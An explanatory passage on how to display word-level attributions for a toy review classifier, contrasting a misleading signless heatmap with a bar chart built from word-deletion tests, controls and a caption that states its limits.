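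Some information, such as random controls and failures, does take up space. A designer might show one control and one failure beside the main picture and put the full set on a linked page. It is harder to say how much any of this will help. Readers can notice that something is wrong and still ignore it, as people seem to have done with the scrambled charts in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. The best experimental support for changing the display itself is the narrower finding by Schuff and colleagues that bars remove the effect of word length.

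### The toy classifier's heatmap, before and after

A typical heatmap of the toy classifier (+1 for "interesting", −2 for "Iran", −0.5 for "disappointed") might shade each word by the size of its weight and ignore the sign:

| Interesting | movie about the history of | Iran, | only | disappointed | that it's so short. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium red | white | dark red | white | light red | white |

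*Before: "Why the classifier rejected this review."*

The scores are correct, but the picture and the caption mislead. "Interesting" looks like a reason for the rejection, although it raised the total. "Disappointed" looks like a minor reason, but a reader may mistake it for the main one because it is a long, negative word that makes sense as a reason to reject. The picture doesn't show whether removing any of these words would have changed the verdict.

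The new version uses bars, with one block per half point. The designer deletes each of the 13 words in turn and reruns the classifier each time, making 14 runs including the original.

| Word | Effect on the total | Verdict without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | ████ −2.0 | **positive** |
| interesting | ██ +1.0 | negative |
| disappointed | █ −0.5 | negative |
| each of the ten other words | 0 | negative |
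| unexplained | 0 | |

*After: "Effect of each word on this review's total of −1.5, measured by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Deleting 'Iran' changed the verdict to positive. Deleting any other single word did not. Not tested: other reviews, combinations of words, or replacing 'Iran' with another country."*

The ten other words serve as a control. They have no effect in this classifier, but most would have some effect in a real network, and readers could compare their bars with the one for "Iran" to judge whether it was unusually long. The row for the unexplained part is zero because the three bars add up to exactly −1.5. With a real network they generally would not, and this row would show the difference.

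The new version is bigger and has a much longer caption. To find out whether it is worth the space, the designer could show each version to a different group and ask whether the classifier would have accepted the review without the word "disappointed". The correct answer is no. If people who see the bars still say yes, the designer needs to change the display again, even though every number in it is right.
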